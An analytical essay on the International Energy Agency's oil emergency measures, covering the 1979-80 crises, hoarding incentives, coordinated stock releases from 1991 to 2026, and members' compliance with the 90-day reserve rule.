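Ministers met in May and found that the shortfall of 2 million barrels a day persisted. David Howell, the British energy secretary, who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that "the real answer lies in moderating demand" (Hansard, 1979). Members had agreed in March to use their stocks flexibly, but they also wanted enough oil in reserve for the following winter, so companies had good reason to keep buying.

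### Bidding for single cargoes

Most oil companies bought their crude under long-term contracts and used the spot market only to fill gaps. GAO explains that the spot market's small size could make it unstable. About 30 million barrels a day moved in international trade, so if 5 percent was spot oil, the spot market handled 1.5 million. A 2 percent increase in total demand, or 0.6 million barrels a day, would therefore raise demand for spot oil by 40 percent if all the additional buyers went there.

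In late February 1979 spot prices reached twice the official price, according to Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets*. Some producers cancelled contracts to sell that oil on the spot market, and the customers who lost those contracts had to bid there too. Other producers made companies buy a single expensive cargo to get a long-term contract. Exporters also cited high spot prices as a reason to raise contract prices.

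Nobody could spread the loss in 1979 as the multinationals had done in 1973. According to Gottlieb, the multinationals' share of the oil trade had fallen from 90 percent to about half. Many more refiners, traders and governments were negotiating for themselves, and almost every IEA member bought spot cargoes or made direct deals with producers.

Europeans and Japanese probably relied on the spot market more than Americans did. GAO cites estimates that spot sales made up over a quarter of world crude trade in 1979, but it found that they made up only about 9 percent of American crude imports between April 1979 and February 1980. The European Community and Japan were the other main importers, so if the estimates are roughly right, their companies must have bought much of the remaining spot crude.

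American policy in 1979 was inconsistent. Early in the year the government privately asked companies to limit their spot purchases, and in April it suspended purchases for its strategic reserve because it feared the effect on prices. In May, however, it advised companies that spot purchases might be necessary. In June, at a summit in Tokyo, the United States and six other large importers pledged to encourage companies to moderate their spot buying. Late in the year the American government sold oil from its own Elk Hills field at close to the highest spot prices in the world, and some countries then cited the sale when they raised their own prices.

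### The American subsidy

By May, American drivers were queuing for petrol, and officials feared a shortage of heating oil the next winter. The US government therefore subsidised imports of distillate, the group of fuels that includes heating oil and diesel, by $5 a barrel. The European Community protested because the subsidy gave traders a reason to send European supplies to the United States. Howell supported the protest. According to Hansard, he told Parliament in June that the Americans had said the subsidy affected only a small part of the distillate traded in their country, and had expressed regret for not consulting their partners.

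GAO later found no abnormal growth in American distillate imports, so Europe probably lost little oil. The damage to the March agreement was more serious, because the agency's most influential member was paying companies to import more while asking its allies to import less.

Milner (1989), in *Domestic and International Sources of Cooperation*, traces such behaviour to domestic politics. The United States controlled the price of domestic crude and spread the benefit among refiners through a system of "entitlements", which in effect subsidised foreign oil. Importers, refiners and consumers gained at the expense of domestic producers. Milner argues that the United States could not have kept a serious promise to limit imports while this policy lasted. GAO's findings complicate the argument a little, because the entitlements formula did not account for the very high spot prices of 1979 and so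 penalised companies that paid them. But price controls still protected American consumers from part of the price rise that should have led them to use less.

### Sweden asks for help

By March 1979 the agency's staff had found that some members were losing more than 7 percent of their supply, enough to meet the selective trigger. In late May Sweden formally asked the Board to activate it. Gottlieb puts Sweden's loss at 7.7 percent and reports that Denmark also asked for help, though the IEA records only the Swedish request.

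The staff had not made a formal finding, so Sweden needed a majority for activation, which it did not get. The Board asked the staff to study the case further and consult oil companies. They attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems and Sweden's own price controls. In June the agency's executive director found several large companies willing to consider helping, and the shortage then eased as its causes faded.

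Once Sweden had absorbed the first 7 percent itself, it could claim only 0.7 percent of its normal consumption, which the other members could easily have supplied. Their reluctance must have had more to do with what activation would signal, or with whether Sweden deserved help.

According to Gottlieb, Board members suspected that Sweden, whose price ceiling gave companies a reason to sell their oil elsewhere, was taking advantage of the system. They also feared that activating the system would cause panic and hoarding. Gottlieb quotes the political scientist Kapstein, who objects that the system existed precisely to prevent a scramble for oil. Gottlieb himself believes that members would never have accepted the cuts that sharing required. The small size of Sweden's request counts against this, at least for 1979. But if the Board would not grant even that request, a government with a larger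 shortage had little reason to rely on the system and more reason to buy oil while it could.

### Import ceilings

Members then tried to make their promises more precise. In 1977 they had set a common target of importing no more than 26 million barrels of oil a day in 1985. After the Tokyo summit they lowered it to 24.6 million, and in December 1979 ministers gave each member its own ceiling for 1980. The agency did not set such ceilings again in its first twenty years.

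The ceilings addressed the most obvious weakness of the March pledge by giving each government its own number to answer for. They were still political commitments, not legal ones. According to Gottlieb, governments protected themselves by declaring figures above their usual imports. A ceiling set that high limits a country only if its imports grow.

Imports then fell for other reasons. In 1979 ministers already worried that they might meet the 1985 target mainly because their economies were growing more slowly than planned. By May 1980 they expected imports to be well below that target. In March 1981 several governments had difficulty accepting specific numbers, and when ministers listed their commitments two years later, they no longer mentioned the targets.

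### The second shock

The war that began in September 1980 blocked all of Iraq's exports, about 3 million barrels a day, and about 1 million from Iran. Together, these losses were twice the net loss of early 1979, but other producers could replace some of the missing oil. The Cato Institute estimates that world supply fell by about 2.6 percent. By that measure the second shock was milder than the first, but in October buyers could not know how long the war would last or how far it would spread.

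When the Board met that month, members agreed to urge companies and public buyers to refrain from "any abnormal purchases on the spot market". They also agreed to draw enough oil from storage in the fourth quarter to balance supply and demand. Prices kept rising, and by December spot oil cost around $40 a barrel, a third more than a few months earlier. Japan agreed to pay Kuwait a premium of $5 a barrel for guaranteed supplies.

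In December ministers extended the October measures into 1981. They asked buyers with ample stocks to postpone purchases and use the oil they had, and were willing to let countries in particular difficulty go below the 90-day reserve. Better-off buyers were to help those with neither stocks nor suppliers.

These requests were easier to carry out than the March 1979 pledge. To cut consumption by 5 percent, a government had to change the habits of millions of drivers and householders, whereas in 1980 it had to persuade a limited number of companies to avoid buying on the spot market and sell oil they already owned. Gottlieb reports that in the fourth quarter of 1980, stocks fell at twice the normal rate and emergency purchases stayed below their 1979 level. The worst was over by January 1981, although the war continued.

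### Turkey runs low

Turkey had obtained 60 percent of its oil from Iran and Iraq. It also had little foreign currency and low stocks, and the war had closed a pipeline it relied on. According to Gottlieb, Turkey asked for the sharing system to be activated, and the Board declined after long talks, while Turkish reserves fell to about five days of supply. The IEA's history describes consultations and a search for assistance but does not mention a formal request. In both accounts, oil began to arrive through the pipeline again in January 1981, before the agency had arranged a solution.

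The sharing system might not have rescued Turkey either, since the government would still have had to pay the market price.

Ministers had nonetheless created a lighter procedure for such cases. The executive director would identify and consult countries that were badly short, then look for companies that could supply them at prices in line with comparable commercial deals. One purpose was to keep members from becoming short enough to invoke the selective trigger. GAO called this an "informal sharing system" and warned that it might lack a basis in American law, since Congress had assumed that oil sharing would begin only after a 7 percent loss. The State and Energy departments disagreed with GAO's description.

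### When does it pay to hoard?

People can't reduce their oil use much in the short run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1, a price increase of 10 percent reduces consumption by only 1 percent. So if supply falls by 4 percent, the price must rise by about 40 percent to reduce consumption by the same amount. If buyers also take another 3 percent off the market to fill their tanks, consumption has to fall by 7 percent and the price rises by about 70 percent.

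This rule of thumb understates large changes. If the elasticity is 0.1 all along the demand curve, the price rises by 50 percent without hoarding and by 107 percent with it. The second figure is close to the actual rise in contract prices in 1979. Nobody knows the elasticity precisely enough to treat the match as proof, but moderate hoarding could have accounted for half of the increase.

Suppose ten countries each import 3 million barrels a day, world supply is 50 million, and oil costs $20 a barrel. If only one country buys another 0.15 million barrels a day for storage, it removes 0.3 percent of world supply and raises the price by 3 percent, or 60 cents. Its own import bill rises by $1.8 million a day, and the other nine countries together pay $16.2 million a day more.

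A frightened government might value the extra stock at $3 million a day more than it pays for the oil. If it hoards alone, its net gain is $1.2 million a day. But if all ten countries hoard, the price rises by $6 a barrel, and each pays another $18 million a day for security it values at $3 million.

| Gain or loss for one country ($ million a day) | The other nine hold back | The other nine hoard |
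|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −16.2 |
| It hoards, and fears a cutoff whatever the others do | +1.2 | −15.0 |
| It hoards, but fears a cutoff only if the others hoard | −0.8 | −15.0 |

A government that fears a cutoff even if no one else hoards does better by hoarding, whatever the others choose. Yet all ten would be better off if nobody hoarded, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each government gains by breaking the promise. Each needs another reason to keep its word, such as a penalty or the prospect of losing help in a later crisis.

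Other governments may fear mainly that the rest will hoard. If the others hold back, such a government expects oil to keep arriving and values the additional stock at only $1 million a day, less than the $1.8 million that hoarding would add to its import bill. It will therefore hoard only if it doesn't trust the others to hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Reliable information about stocks and purchases may be enough to prevent hoarding, because no government in this position wants to break a promise that the others are keeping.

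Releasing oil works the same way in reverse. A country that sells 0.15 million barrels a day from its reserve lowers the price by 60 cents for everyone. It gives up all the security the oil provided but receives only a tenth of the importers' savings.

Large importers have a better reason to hold back. If one country accounted for 9 million of the 30 million barrels imported each day, buying the same 0.15 million barrels would add $5.4 million a day to its own bill. It would hold back even if it was frightened and did not trust other countries. The United States was the largest importer in 1979, but its price controls hid part of this cost from the companies and drivers who decided how much to buy.

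### Rival explanations of 1980

*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) argues that governments can cooperate without a dominant power because international institutions help them make and keep agreements. On this view, the IEA mattered most as a place to bargain and exchange information. *International agencies and the art of the possible* (Keohane, 1982) observes that the IEA used none of its formal emergency powers in 1979-80, and instead worked by persuading governments and companies to restrain demand, even out shortages and manage their stocks sensibly. Keohane suggests that the agency's monitoring and calm advice may have done as much as anything else to keep the price down in 1980.

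Keohane's book also offers a good test of that claim, based on its distinction between cooperation and harmony. Cooperation requires governments to adjust their policies to one another, whereas in harmony the policies they choose for selfish reasons already suit the others. The test is whether buyers would have drawn down their stocks in 1980 if nobody had asked them to.

In a 1982 study that the IEA quotes in its history, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave thought that the oil companies would probably have held back in 1980 anyway, because business was slack, tanks were full and interest rates were high. At 15 percent interest, for example, holding a $35 barrel for a year costs more than $5. In 1979, by contrast, a company that bought early could expect its oil to gain value as contract prices rose. Badger and Belgrave still gave governments considerable credit for staying out of the bidding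 and for signalling that they would let companies use the 90-day reserves. The companies therefore seem to have held back mostly out of self-interest, while the governments' restraint looks at least partly like cooperation.

Gottlieb doubts that the agency made much difference. He argues that in matters as vital as oil, states keep to common rules only if one state is powerful enough to enforce them and to supply oil in an emergency. The United States had lost that position by 1973, so he expects members to defect in a serious crisis, as they did in 1979. He attributes the calmer outcome of 1980 to a recession, which had reduced demand, and to producers outside OPEC, which had come to supply about half of the West's oil. Saudi Arabia also raised its output in return for American promises of protection and the sale of AWACS radar aircraft.

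Gottlieb adds that the IEA's recommendations can hardly explain why the results differed, because they were almost the same in both crises. But they did change. In 1979 the agency concentrated on reducing consumption and worried about preserving stocks, while in 1980 it asked buyers to use their stocks and stay out of the spot market. Gottlieb's own theory also has a problem, because the United States did not regain its dominance in oil between the two crises. A lack of American power therefore cannot by itself explain why members competed in 1979 but held back in 1980. The Saudi increase fits his theory best, since a state with spare oil supplied it and American power helped bring it about.

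Large stocks and weak demand explain the change more directly. A country with 138 days of stocks has less to gain from another barrel than a country with 113. Demand for OPEC's oil also fell by nearly 40 percent between 1979 and 1982 (Gately 1986). In terms of the example, most governments no longer valued additional oil enough to hoard it as long as the others held back.

Stock figures can rise even when members add no oil, because the IEA measures stocks against the previous year's imports. The figure rose again, to 159 days in July 1981, although members had drawn oil from storage during the winter. A 13 percent fall in imports would have been enough to raise it from 138 days to 159. The increase between 1979 and 1980 more likely reflects real purchases, because consumption had been stable in 1979.

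Stocks cannot be the whole explanation either. In July 1979 members as a group already held 23 days more than the required 90, and buyers still competed. In the autumn of 1980 they held much more, and spot prices still rose by a third. Companies also have to believe that they can replace the oil they sell, and the agency's reports and the governments' restraint probably helped to persuade them. But the market seems to have been the main reason for the calm, and members followed the agency's advice when doing so required little sacrifice. Much of the calm also came from stocks that had been bought at very high prices in the panic of 1979.

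### Would prices do better than sharing?

In the 1980s several economists, including Douglas Bohi and Michael Toman, Glenn Hubbard and Robert Weiner, and George Horwich and David Weimer, argued that prices reallocate oil better than sharing rules do. If exporters embargo one country, its refiners can outbid others for oil from elsewhere, and the embargoed oil goes to the customers who lost those cargoes. All importers share the cost through a higher price. A rule that moves oil at the market price therefore mostly duplicates what traders would do anyway. If the rule sets a lower price, companies have a reason to withhold oil, and some of the oil that is sold goes to people who need it less.

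The events of 1979 gave this argument considerable support. Sweden ran short partly because its price controls had discouraged companies from supplying it. Moving oil among members under the sharing system could not have lowered the world price, because it would have left the total supply unchanged. The system's rules on demand restraint and reserves could have helped, but they applied only after a 7 percent loss of supply, and a loss of about 4 percent was enough to make members compete for oil.

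American experience with sharing at home was also discouraging, because it increased bidding for oil abroad. The government required some oil companies to sell crude to refiners that were short of it. Fourteen companies had to supply two large refiners in this way. GAO found that seven of them increased their dependence on spot oil in early 1980, and some of them attributed this to the forced sales. One of the two refiners also bought more spot oil, perhaps because the cheap crude it had received allowed it to afford more.

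Alvin Alm, writing in 1981, preferred large public and private stocks and allocation through the market, combined with rebates. He doubted that the sharing agreement would work, because so much oil was already committed under special deals between governments.

Keohane replies that governments will not leave the market alone. Without cooperation they intervene one by one, whatever economists recommend. In 1979 the United States subsidised imports, Sweden held down its prices and others made private deals with producers, so the realistic alternative to common rules was competing national policies. Even an undisturbed market would not prevent hoarding. In the example, the country that hoards pays $1.8 million of the daily cost and the other importers pay $16.2 million, but the market price does not make it take their share into account. Prices also could not help Turkey, which was short of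 money as well as oil.

These replies justify agreements about stocks and purchases more than agreements to ship oil between countries. The best argument for a sharing rule is that it might reassure governments. A country certain of receiving oil in an emergency has less reason to hoard, even if nobody ever has to send it any. But this only works if members believe the promise, and the Board had made it harder to believe when it turned Sweden down.

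By 1981 governments were moving towards the economists' position. The new Reagan administration told the other members that it would rely first on market forces and stocks and regarded the sharing system as a last resort. In December the Board adopted a list of lighter measures for future disruptions, including stock releases, demand restraint and discouraging unusual spot purchases. The Board would have to meet promptly in a serious disruption even if the loss was below 7 percent, but no member would have to take any particular measure.

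## How did the system change between 1984 and 2022, and who complied?

The measures that members listed in 1981 included stock releases (sales of emergency oil into the market), but governments still had no agreed way to plan one together. On 11 July 1984 the Governing Board adopted a procedure for doing so early in a crisis, even if the loss of oil supply was below 7 percent. Members never activated the sharing system, but they carried out five coordinated stock releases between 1991 and 2022.

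### The decision of July 1984

The procedure begins when the Board's chairman finds that a significant net loss of world oil supply has occurred or is imminent. The Board must then meet promptly, and the countries able to contribute discuss how much oil to release and for how long. Each government decides its own share. Every member must help restore the balance between supply and demand, but it may do so by restraining consumption or switching to other fuels instead of selling oil.

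In a 1984 paper that the IEA quotes in its history, the agency's staff argued that drawing on oil stocks works faster than other measures because it adds supply at once, and that announcing it can calm buyers. Governments have also paid for the oil before the crisis, so using it adds little to the cost of the disruption. According to GAO, the staff had calculated that stocks equal to about six days of consumption could have covered the shortfall in the first three months of the Iranian disruption.

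Selling stocks was also much simpler than reallocating cargoes. To share oil, the agency would have needed accurate figures for every member, an accepted price for each delivery and perhaps government orders to companies. In a stock sale, companies bid for the oil and traders move it to wherever buyers pay most. The extra supply lowers the price for all importers, including those that receive none of it. A few members can start without the others, and non-members can join in, which mattered in 1984 because France had not yet joined the agency.

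The United States pressed hardest for the change, partly because its reliance on higher prices to restrain demand had alarmed its allies. In the 1983 test of the sharing system, American officials projected that the price of crude oil would have to rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months. Other members objected that such prices would spread abroad and discourage companies from offering oil for sharing. In early 1984 the United States promised that in a major disruption it would ordinarily sell large amounts of oil early from its government stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. It then urged the other members to prepare their own stocks.

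In exchange for this flexibility, members gave up the automatic start the founders had wanted. A stock release needs a political decision, and the 1984 procedure does not require any member to sell a particular amount. GAO noted in 1985 that only a few members had said they were willing to use stocks early. It also warned that some might refuse to sell much if others could benefit from the lower price without contributing.

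In February 1995 the Board nevertheless went further, deciding that members would normally try stock releases and demand restraint first, even after a loss large enough to set off the general trigger. By then the spot market carried most international oil, and spot volume had grown perhaps twentyfold since the agency's founding. The treaty did not change, so the sharing system remained available as a last resort. In Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* (1999), the agency's executive director, Robert Priddle, called stocks "the mainstay of the system".

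### The Gulf War release of 1991

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations embargo that followed, removed 4.3 million barrels of oil a day from the market. A week after the invasion, the Board concluded that other producers and existing stocks could cover the loss. Members' average import price rose from $16 a barrel in July to about $34 in October, but they still released no stocks. The agency's policy was to respond to shortages, not high prices, and producers such as Saudi Arabia and Venezuela had raised their output.

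On 11 January 1991, with war approaching, members adopted a plan to provide 2.5 million barrels a day. Helga Steeg, the executive director, activated it on 17 January, when the air campaign began. All twenty-one members had pledged something, as had Finland, France and Iceland, which did not yet belong to the agency. The IEA gives each country's pledge by type of measure:

| Thousand barrels a day | Stocks | Demand restraint | Other measures | Total |
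|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,125 | 0 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Japan | 350 | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| Germany | 169 | 18 | 0 | 187 |
| Italy | 74 | 24 | 32 | 130 |
| France | 59 | 58 | 9 | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Spain | 0 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Australia | 0 | 33 | 13 | 46 |
| Turkey | 0 | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Sweden | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The United States pledged 45 percent of the total and more than half of the stocks. Spain, Australia, Turkey, Sweden and Luxembourg offered no stocks. They offered demand restraint instead and, in some cases, fuel switching or extra production. The 1984 decision allowed these substitutes, but other members could not check them as easily as an auction of crude oil, which leaves a record. A small fall in Spanish consumption, for example, might have happened anyway.

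Deliveries were smaller than the pledges. Buyers took only about half the oil that the American government and the German stockholding agency offered. Japan let its companies hold four days' less oil in reserve, which freed 1.4 million tonnes for sale. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, argued that the amount on offer mattered more than the amount delivered, because it reassured traders that they could get oil if they needed it. The Board ended the plan on 6 March, within a week of the end of the fighting.

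The price fell steeply after the war began, but the release coincided with the first Allied successes, so the timing is weak evidence that the release caused the fall. Critics also point to the increase in OPEC production and say the stocks came too late to matter. Kilian and Zhou (2019), in *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, tried to separate these causes with a statistical model of the world oil market in which private companies may store more oil when the government sells. They estimate that the American releases after the invasion of Kuwait had lowered the price by only $2 a barrel after seven months.

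### Katrina and Libya

Members next released stocks in September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina damaged oil platforms and refineries on the American Gulf Coast, and again in June 2011, during the civil war in Libya. Each disruption cut supply by about 1.5 million barrels a day, and each time members pledged 60 million barrels, half of them from the United States. The United States sold only 11 million of the 30 million barrels of crude it offered in 2005, but it sold its full share in 2011.

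Kilian and Zhou estimate that the American sales lowered the oil price by $3 a barrel after three months in 2005 and by as much as $12 after four months in 2011. Private stocks tended to rise in the short run when the government released oil, which offset part of the effect. Their estimates cover only the American reserve and exclude the effect of other members' contributions. The IEA's deputy executive director made a modest claim for the 2011 release, telling the US Senate that it had "played at least a partial role" in avoiding a damaging price spike.

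The United States has also lent oil to companies, which must later return it with some extra oil as interest. These loans help during a short interruption, but Kilian and Zhou find that they eventually raise the price, whereas emergency sales lower it.

### Two releases in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and many buyers began to avoid Russian oil. On 1 March IEA members unanimously agreed to release 60 million barrels, and their pledges later reached 62.7 million. According to *IEA oil stock release following Russia invasion tops 60 million barrels*, a Reuters report, the United States promised 30 million barrels, Japan 7.5 million, South Korea 4.4 million and Germany 3.2 million. The announcement did not reassure traders, and two days later the oil price approached $120 a barrel.

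S&P Global's *IEA agrees second emergency stock release; to publish details 'early next week'* (2022) reported that members agreed on a second release on 1 April, when analysts expected Russia to shut in 2.8 million barrels a day of production. Members pledged 120 million barrels over six months. The United States again provided half, and Japan contributed 15 million barrels. Each government chose an amount "given its domestic circumstances", in the IEA's words. Ireland nevertheless described its 451,000 barrels as its pro-rata contribution, according to Forecourt Retailer.

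Together the two releases came to 182.7 million barrels, or 9 percent of members' emergency reserves. About three-quarters came from public stocks, the IEA (2022) reported. For the rest, about 45 million barrels, governments reduced the amount of oil that companies had to hold. This allowed companies to sell the oil but did not require them to, so a company that expected higher prices could keep its oil. European members relied mainly on this method in the second release. The IEA's country figures for 2022 are pledges, so they do not show how much of this oil reached consumers.

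The US Treasury published an estimate of the effect on American petrol prices while the releases were still under way. *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* (Harris and Wolfram, 2022) covered 180 million barrels from the United States, including its share of the second coordinated release, and 60 million from its partners. It estimated that the sales had lowered the price by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, with the American oil alone accounting for 13 to 31 cents.

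The main method resembles the elasticity calculation for 1979. The combined sales of 1.33 million barrels a day were about 1.3 percent of world consumption. Without them, and with an elasticity of 0.08, the price would have had to be about 17 percent higher to reduce consumption by that amount. At roughly $105 a barrel, that is $17.50 a barrel, or 42 cents a gallon. With an elasticity of 0.20, the increase would be 17 cents a gallon.

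The estimate is probably too high. Harris and Wolfram assumed that other producers would not have pumped more oil at a higher price. They also assumed that petrol prices fell by as much as crude prices, though they acknowledged that tight refining capacity might have kept petrol prices from falling that far. They left out the 17 million barrels added to private American stocks between late March and mid-July, which they considered minor. Still, the releases were much larger than those of 1991 and 2005, so they could plausibly have had a larger effect.

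### The 90-day rule on paper

A government can contribute to a release only if it has oil to sell. In October 1984 six members held less than the required 90 days of net imports in stock, and GAO found that most of the six were short by 10 days or more. By January 1988 three of the eighteen net importers were short, with 42, 75 and 82 days. They accounted for only about 6 percent of the group's total requirement, so compliance looked good. But GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1989) concluded that meeting the rule was not a reliable sign of how well a member could cope with a disruption.

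Much of the oil that members counted was needed to keep refineries and terminals running. Pumps cannot reach the oil at the bottom of a storage tank, and companies need working stocks to blend fuels and cover the gaps between deliveries. Companies could use some of this oil in an emergency, but they would risk breakdowns and local shortages. In March 1983 American companies held 747 million barrels of crude oil and main fuels, of which they needed 630 million for normal operations.

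GAO therefore calculated "accessible emergency stocks", which included government stocks, stocks held by special agencies and the amounts that governments required companies to hold for emergencies. It excluded the oil companies needed for their operations. It also excluded any surplus they held voluntarily, because a company might prefer to keep that oil while prices were rising. In January 1987, the eighteen net importers had 165 days of stocks by the treaty's definition but only 76 days by GAO's. Twelve had less than 60 days, and two had none.

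One of those two members had 250 days of stocks by the IEA's measure of accessible oil, which included voluntary company stocks. An IEA official told GAO that nobody could assume companies would refuse to use such oil in a crisis. GAO's figure is best understood as the amount governments could hope to control, and the amount available may have been larger. But the treaty's figure was too high, because it included oil that consumers could not have used without disrupting the supply system.

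Members could count operating stocks because the treaty's 10 percent deduction was meant only for oil that nobody could use even in the worst emergency. The negotiators had not agreed on how to measure such oil, so the figure was provisional until the Board confirmed it in 1976. Officials later defended the figure as a political compromise, according to *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (Bamberger, 2004), a continuation of the IEA's history by its former legal counsel. The agency's staff acknowledged that actual operating needs were far above 10 percent.

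A stricter definition would have been expensive. In October 1986 the United States proposed that every member hold 90 days of oil under government control, and few supported it. GAO calculated that fifteen members would have had to buy 289 million barrels. The oil and new storage would have cost $7.5 billion, and holding the oil would have cost another $1.5 billion a year, or an average of $3.65 per person. Governments were trying to cut their budgets, and several argued that they could restrain demand instead. Some also thought the Americans needed large stocks mainly because they had no measures to restrain demand.

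### Could members restrain demand?

GAO had already examined that alternative in 1985 and found little proof that it would work. In 1979, members agreed to cut expected consumption by 5 percent, but most averaged only 2.6 percent. The United States and a few others did better, but GAO attributed the American reduction mainly to shortages.

Later tests of the sharing system did not establish whether countries could achieve the required oil savings, because nobody rationed petrol or closed roads. In the 1983 test, every country assumed that its programme would save enough. The agency's staff asked governments how much oil they expected to save but did not ask how well the test had gone. In 1984 the agency reviewed five national programmes and found that one lacked the necessary legal powers and detailed plans.

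A State Department official told GAO that the US administration also feared other governments would delay unpopular restrictions early in a crisis, which would push up the world oil price. Still, several countries had rationing plans that might have worked, and higher prices would also have reduced consumption. But when a government held little oil and promised to restrain demand, the others had to trust a programme that it had never fully tried.

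### Years below the requirement

Compliance worsened in the 1990s, when oil was plentiful. Six members held less than the required 90 days of imports in 1995, and eight did in April 2000. The net importers' combined stocks fell from almost 160 days of imports in the mid-1980s to 111 days. Bamberger describes how companies cut costs by holding less oil. They had even less reason to store it when buyers paid more for immediate delivery than for delivery a few months later. A member that relied on ordinary company stocks could therefore fall below 90 days without any decision by its government.

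The United States began selling oil from its reserve in 1996 to raise money for the federal budget, and Germany sold 400 million marks' worth in 1997. Priddle publicly criticised both governments for what he called a "very disturbing trend". By 1999 he was praising them for rebuilding their stocks.

Other members tried to change how the agency counted oil. In 1998 Spain proposed leaving petroleum coke, a solid fuel made from oil residues, out of its import figures, which would have reduced the reserve it had to hold. The Board refused in 2000. Italy asked to deduct 5 percent for unavailable oil instead of 10, and offered technical evidence that its companies could recover almost all the oil in their tanks. Most members of the group that studied the request opposed any change.

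The agency had few ways to press members that fell short. The Board set a deadline of mid-1996, which some members missed. In 2000 it decided to send letters to Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain. The following year most officials supported extra monthly reports, closer monitoring and telling ministers which countries fell short, but they could not agree on anything tougher. Compliance had improved by February 2003, though the Board still had to remind members that the requirement applied all year.

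Australia was out of compliance for much longer. It fell below 90 days in 2012 and had still not met the requirement ten years later, yet it remained a full member. John Mitchell of the Royal Institute of International Affairs told the Oil & Gas Journal in 1999 that the agency worked through "moral pressure". A government willing to accept criticism could save money by not buying the oil in years without a supply crisis.

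### Selling oil and giving it up

The stock releases were an easier test of cooperation than a call to share oil would have been. A government that sells emergency oil receives the market price, and its own refineries can buy the oil. The government can therefore contribute to a release while improving supply at home, and it chooses how much to sell. Before the 1991 release, the industrial countries held stocks equal to about 150 days of the IEA's net imports. The two releases of 2022 left members with more than nine-tenths of their emergency reserves.

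Under the sharing system, a formula would require state A in the earlier example to send away 0.87 million barrels a day that its own consumers wanted, because B had lost more. A's government would have to defend those shipments while restricting its own citizens' driving or heating. The releases from 1991 to 2022 showed that members would sell part of a large reserve when they expected to benefit from a calmer market, but no government had to order its companies to deliver oil to another member in any of those releases.

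## What did members do in the Strait of Hormuz crisis of 2026?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Tanker traffic soon fell sharply in the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman that carries most of the Gulf's oil exports. Flows dropped by more than 90% from about 20 million barrels a day, nearly a fifth of the world's supply. Within two weeks IEA members agreed on the largest coordinated stock release in the agency's history. Delivering the oil took much longer, and by the autumn some European members had released only part of what they had promised. By then the American president was threatening to stop diesel exports.

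### The March decision

On 11 March the 32 members unanimously agreed to make 400 million barrels available, more than twice as much as in the two releases of 2022 combined. Japan had announced its own release before the formal decision. Governments then submitted national plans, and in a mid-March statement the IEA (2026) gave the timing. Members in Asia and Oceania would start at once, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of the month. Pledges had by then reached 412 million barrels. Later in March the IEA (2026) published a table of national contributions that came to 426 million:

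| Million barrels | Public stocks | Company stocks | Extra production | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 0 | 0 | 172.2 | 40% |
| Japan | 54.0 | 25.8 | 0 | 79.8 | 19% |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 6% |
| South Korea | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | 22.5 | 5% |
| Germany | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 | 5% |
| France | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | 14.6 | 3% |
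| United Kingdom | 0 | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 | 3% |
| Turkey | 0 | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 | 3% |
| Spain | 0 | 11.6 | 0 | 11.6 | 3% |
| Italy | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 2% |
| Twenty others | | | | 46.7 | 11% |
| All members | 280 | 119 | 28 | 426 | 100% |

The United States pledged 40 percent of the release, compared with about half in earlier ones. It accounts for somewhat less than half of the oil members consume, so its contribution was roughly proportional. South Korea and Germany, which each account for about 5 percent of consumption, also made roughly proportional contributions. Japan accounts for only around 7 percent of consumption but pledged 19 percent of the release, about 50 million barrels more than a proportional share.

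Japan buys most of its crude oil from the Gulf, so its own refineries badly needed the oil it released. It announced the release before its partners had agreed on one, and would probably have gone ahead without them. By Keohane's test, its contribution therefore looks more like harmony than cooperation. The joint decision probably mattered more for European members, which depended less on the strait. Much of the benefit of their oil went to other importers, through a lower world price.

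Canada and Mexico, both net exporters, pledged no stocks and instead counted a combined 27.5 million barrels of extra production. It is hard to tell how much of this their companies would have pumped anyway at such high prices. Norway, also a net exporter, pledged 0.4 million barrels from company stocks. Slovakia and Switzerland are members but do not appear in the table. They may have restrained demand instead, as the 1984 procedure allows.

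### Was the loss large enough for oil sharing?

IEA members use about 45 million barrels a day, so the 7 percent threshold for the general trigger is a little over 3 million.

The total loss can be estimated from export figures in the agency's November market report, which Waters summarises in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*. Gulf producers exported 18.4 million barrels a day in October, 26 percent less than before the war, so they must have exported about 25 million before it. Of the October exports, 11.8 million barrels a day went through the strait and the other 6.6 million went by pipelines and other routes. If these other routes carried as much at the worst point of the crisis, when less than 2 million barrels a day passed through the strait, the Gulf was then exporting between 8 and 9 million barrels a day, about 16 million less than before the war.

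Members would have reached the threshold by bearing only a fifth of that loss. Japan and South Korea are among the largest buyers of oil that passes through the strait, so members as a group probably did lose more than 7 percent for a time. They may not have, because the treaty counts members' oil from all sources, and rich importers could replace some of their Gulf cargoes by outbidding other buyers. The loss also looks smaller over the full year, with the November report projecting that world supply will be 4.8 million barrels a day, or about 4.5 percent, lower in 2026 than in 2025, but the treaty does not require the loss to last a year.

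In its two March statements, the agency called the disruption the largest in the history of the oil market but discussed only the collective action. It did not mention the threshold, a finding by the staff or a right to other members' oil. The limits Lantzke set in 1980 cannot explain why members did not use the sharing system, because he said war was one of the causes it was meant for.

A more likely reason is the 1995 decision to try stock releases and demand restraint first. A stock release was also faster. Governments agreed on it eleven days after the war began, while the treaty's timetable allows about 23 days between a finding and the first compulsory measures. Members also had plenty of oil to sell, and in October they still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks alone.

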